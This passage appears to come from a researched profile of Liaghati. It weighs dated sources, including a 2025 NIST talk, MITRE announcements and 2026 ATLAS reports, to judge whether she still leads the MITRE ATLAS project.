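The latest dated evidence of Liaghati's work is *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk she gave for NIST on 9 September 2025 about recent attacks and the community's efforts to prevent them. NIST listed her under MITRE but gave no job title. MITRE's award announcement of February 2025 is the last dated source that calls her a department manager and the leader of ATLAS. The RSA Conference website still shows an older job title.

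Liaghati's name does not appear on the main ATLAS announcements of 2026. The OpenClaw report has no named authors. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, thanked a "Secure AI Project Lead" without naming the person. Rodriguez spoke at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May. Liaghati is not listed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), but a workshop has room for only a few people from each organisation.

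None of this is evidence that she has left MITRE or given up ATLAS. Sundar directs the Center's research, and he also signed its announcement of Secure AI in 2024, when she was leading ATLAS. Cunningham works for the Center too. In 2023 Liaghati told SC Media that she was giving her team "the opportunity to be more externally visible", so she may have been happy for others to sign.

Liaghati and four others wrote the first report on the results of Secure AI, in 2024. None of the five is named as an author on the second, from May 2026. This may mean that ATLAS has a new leader, or only that the Center wrote up its own project this time.
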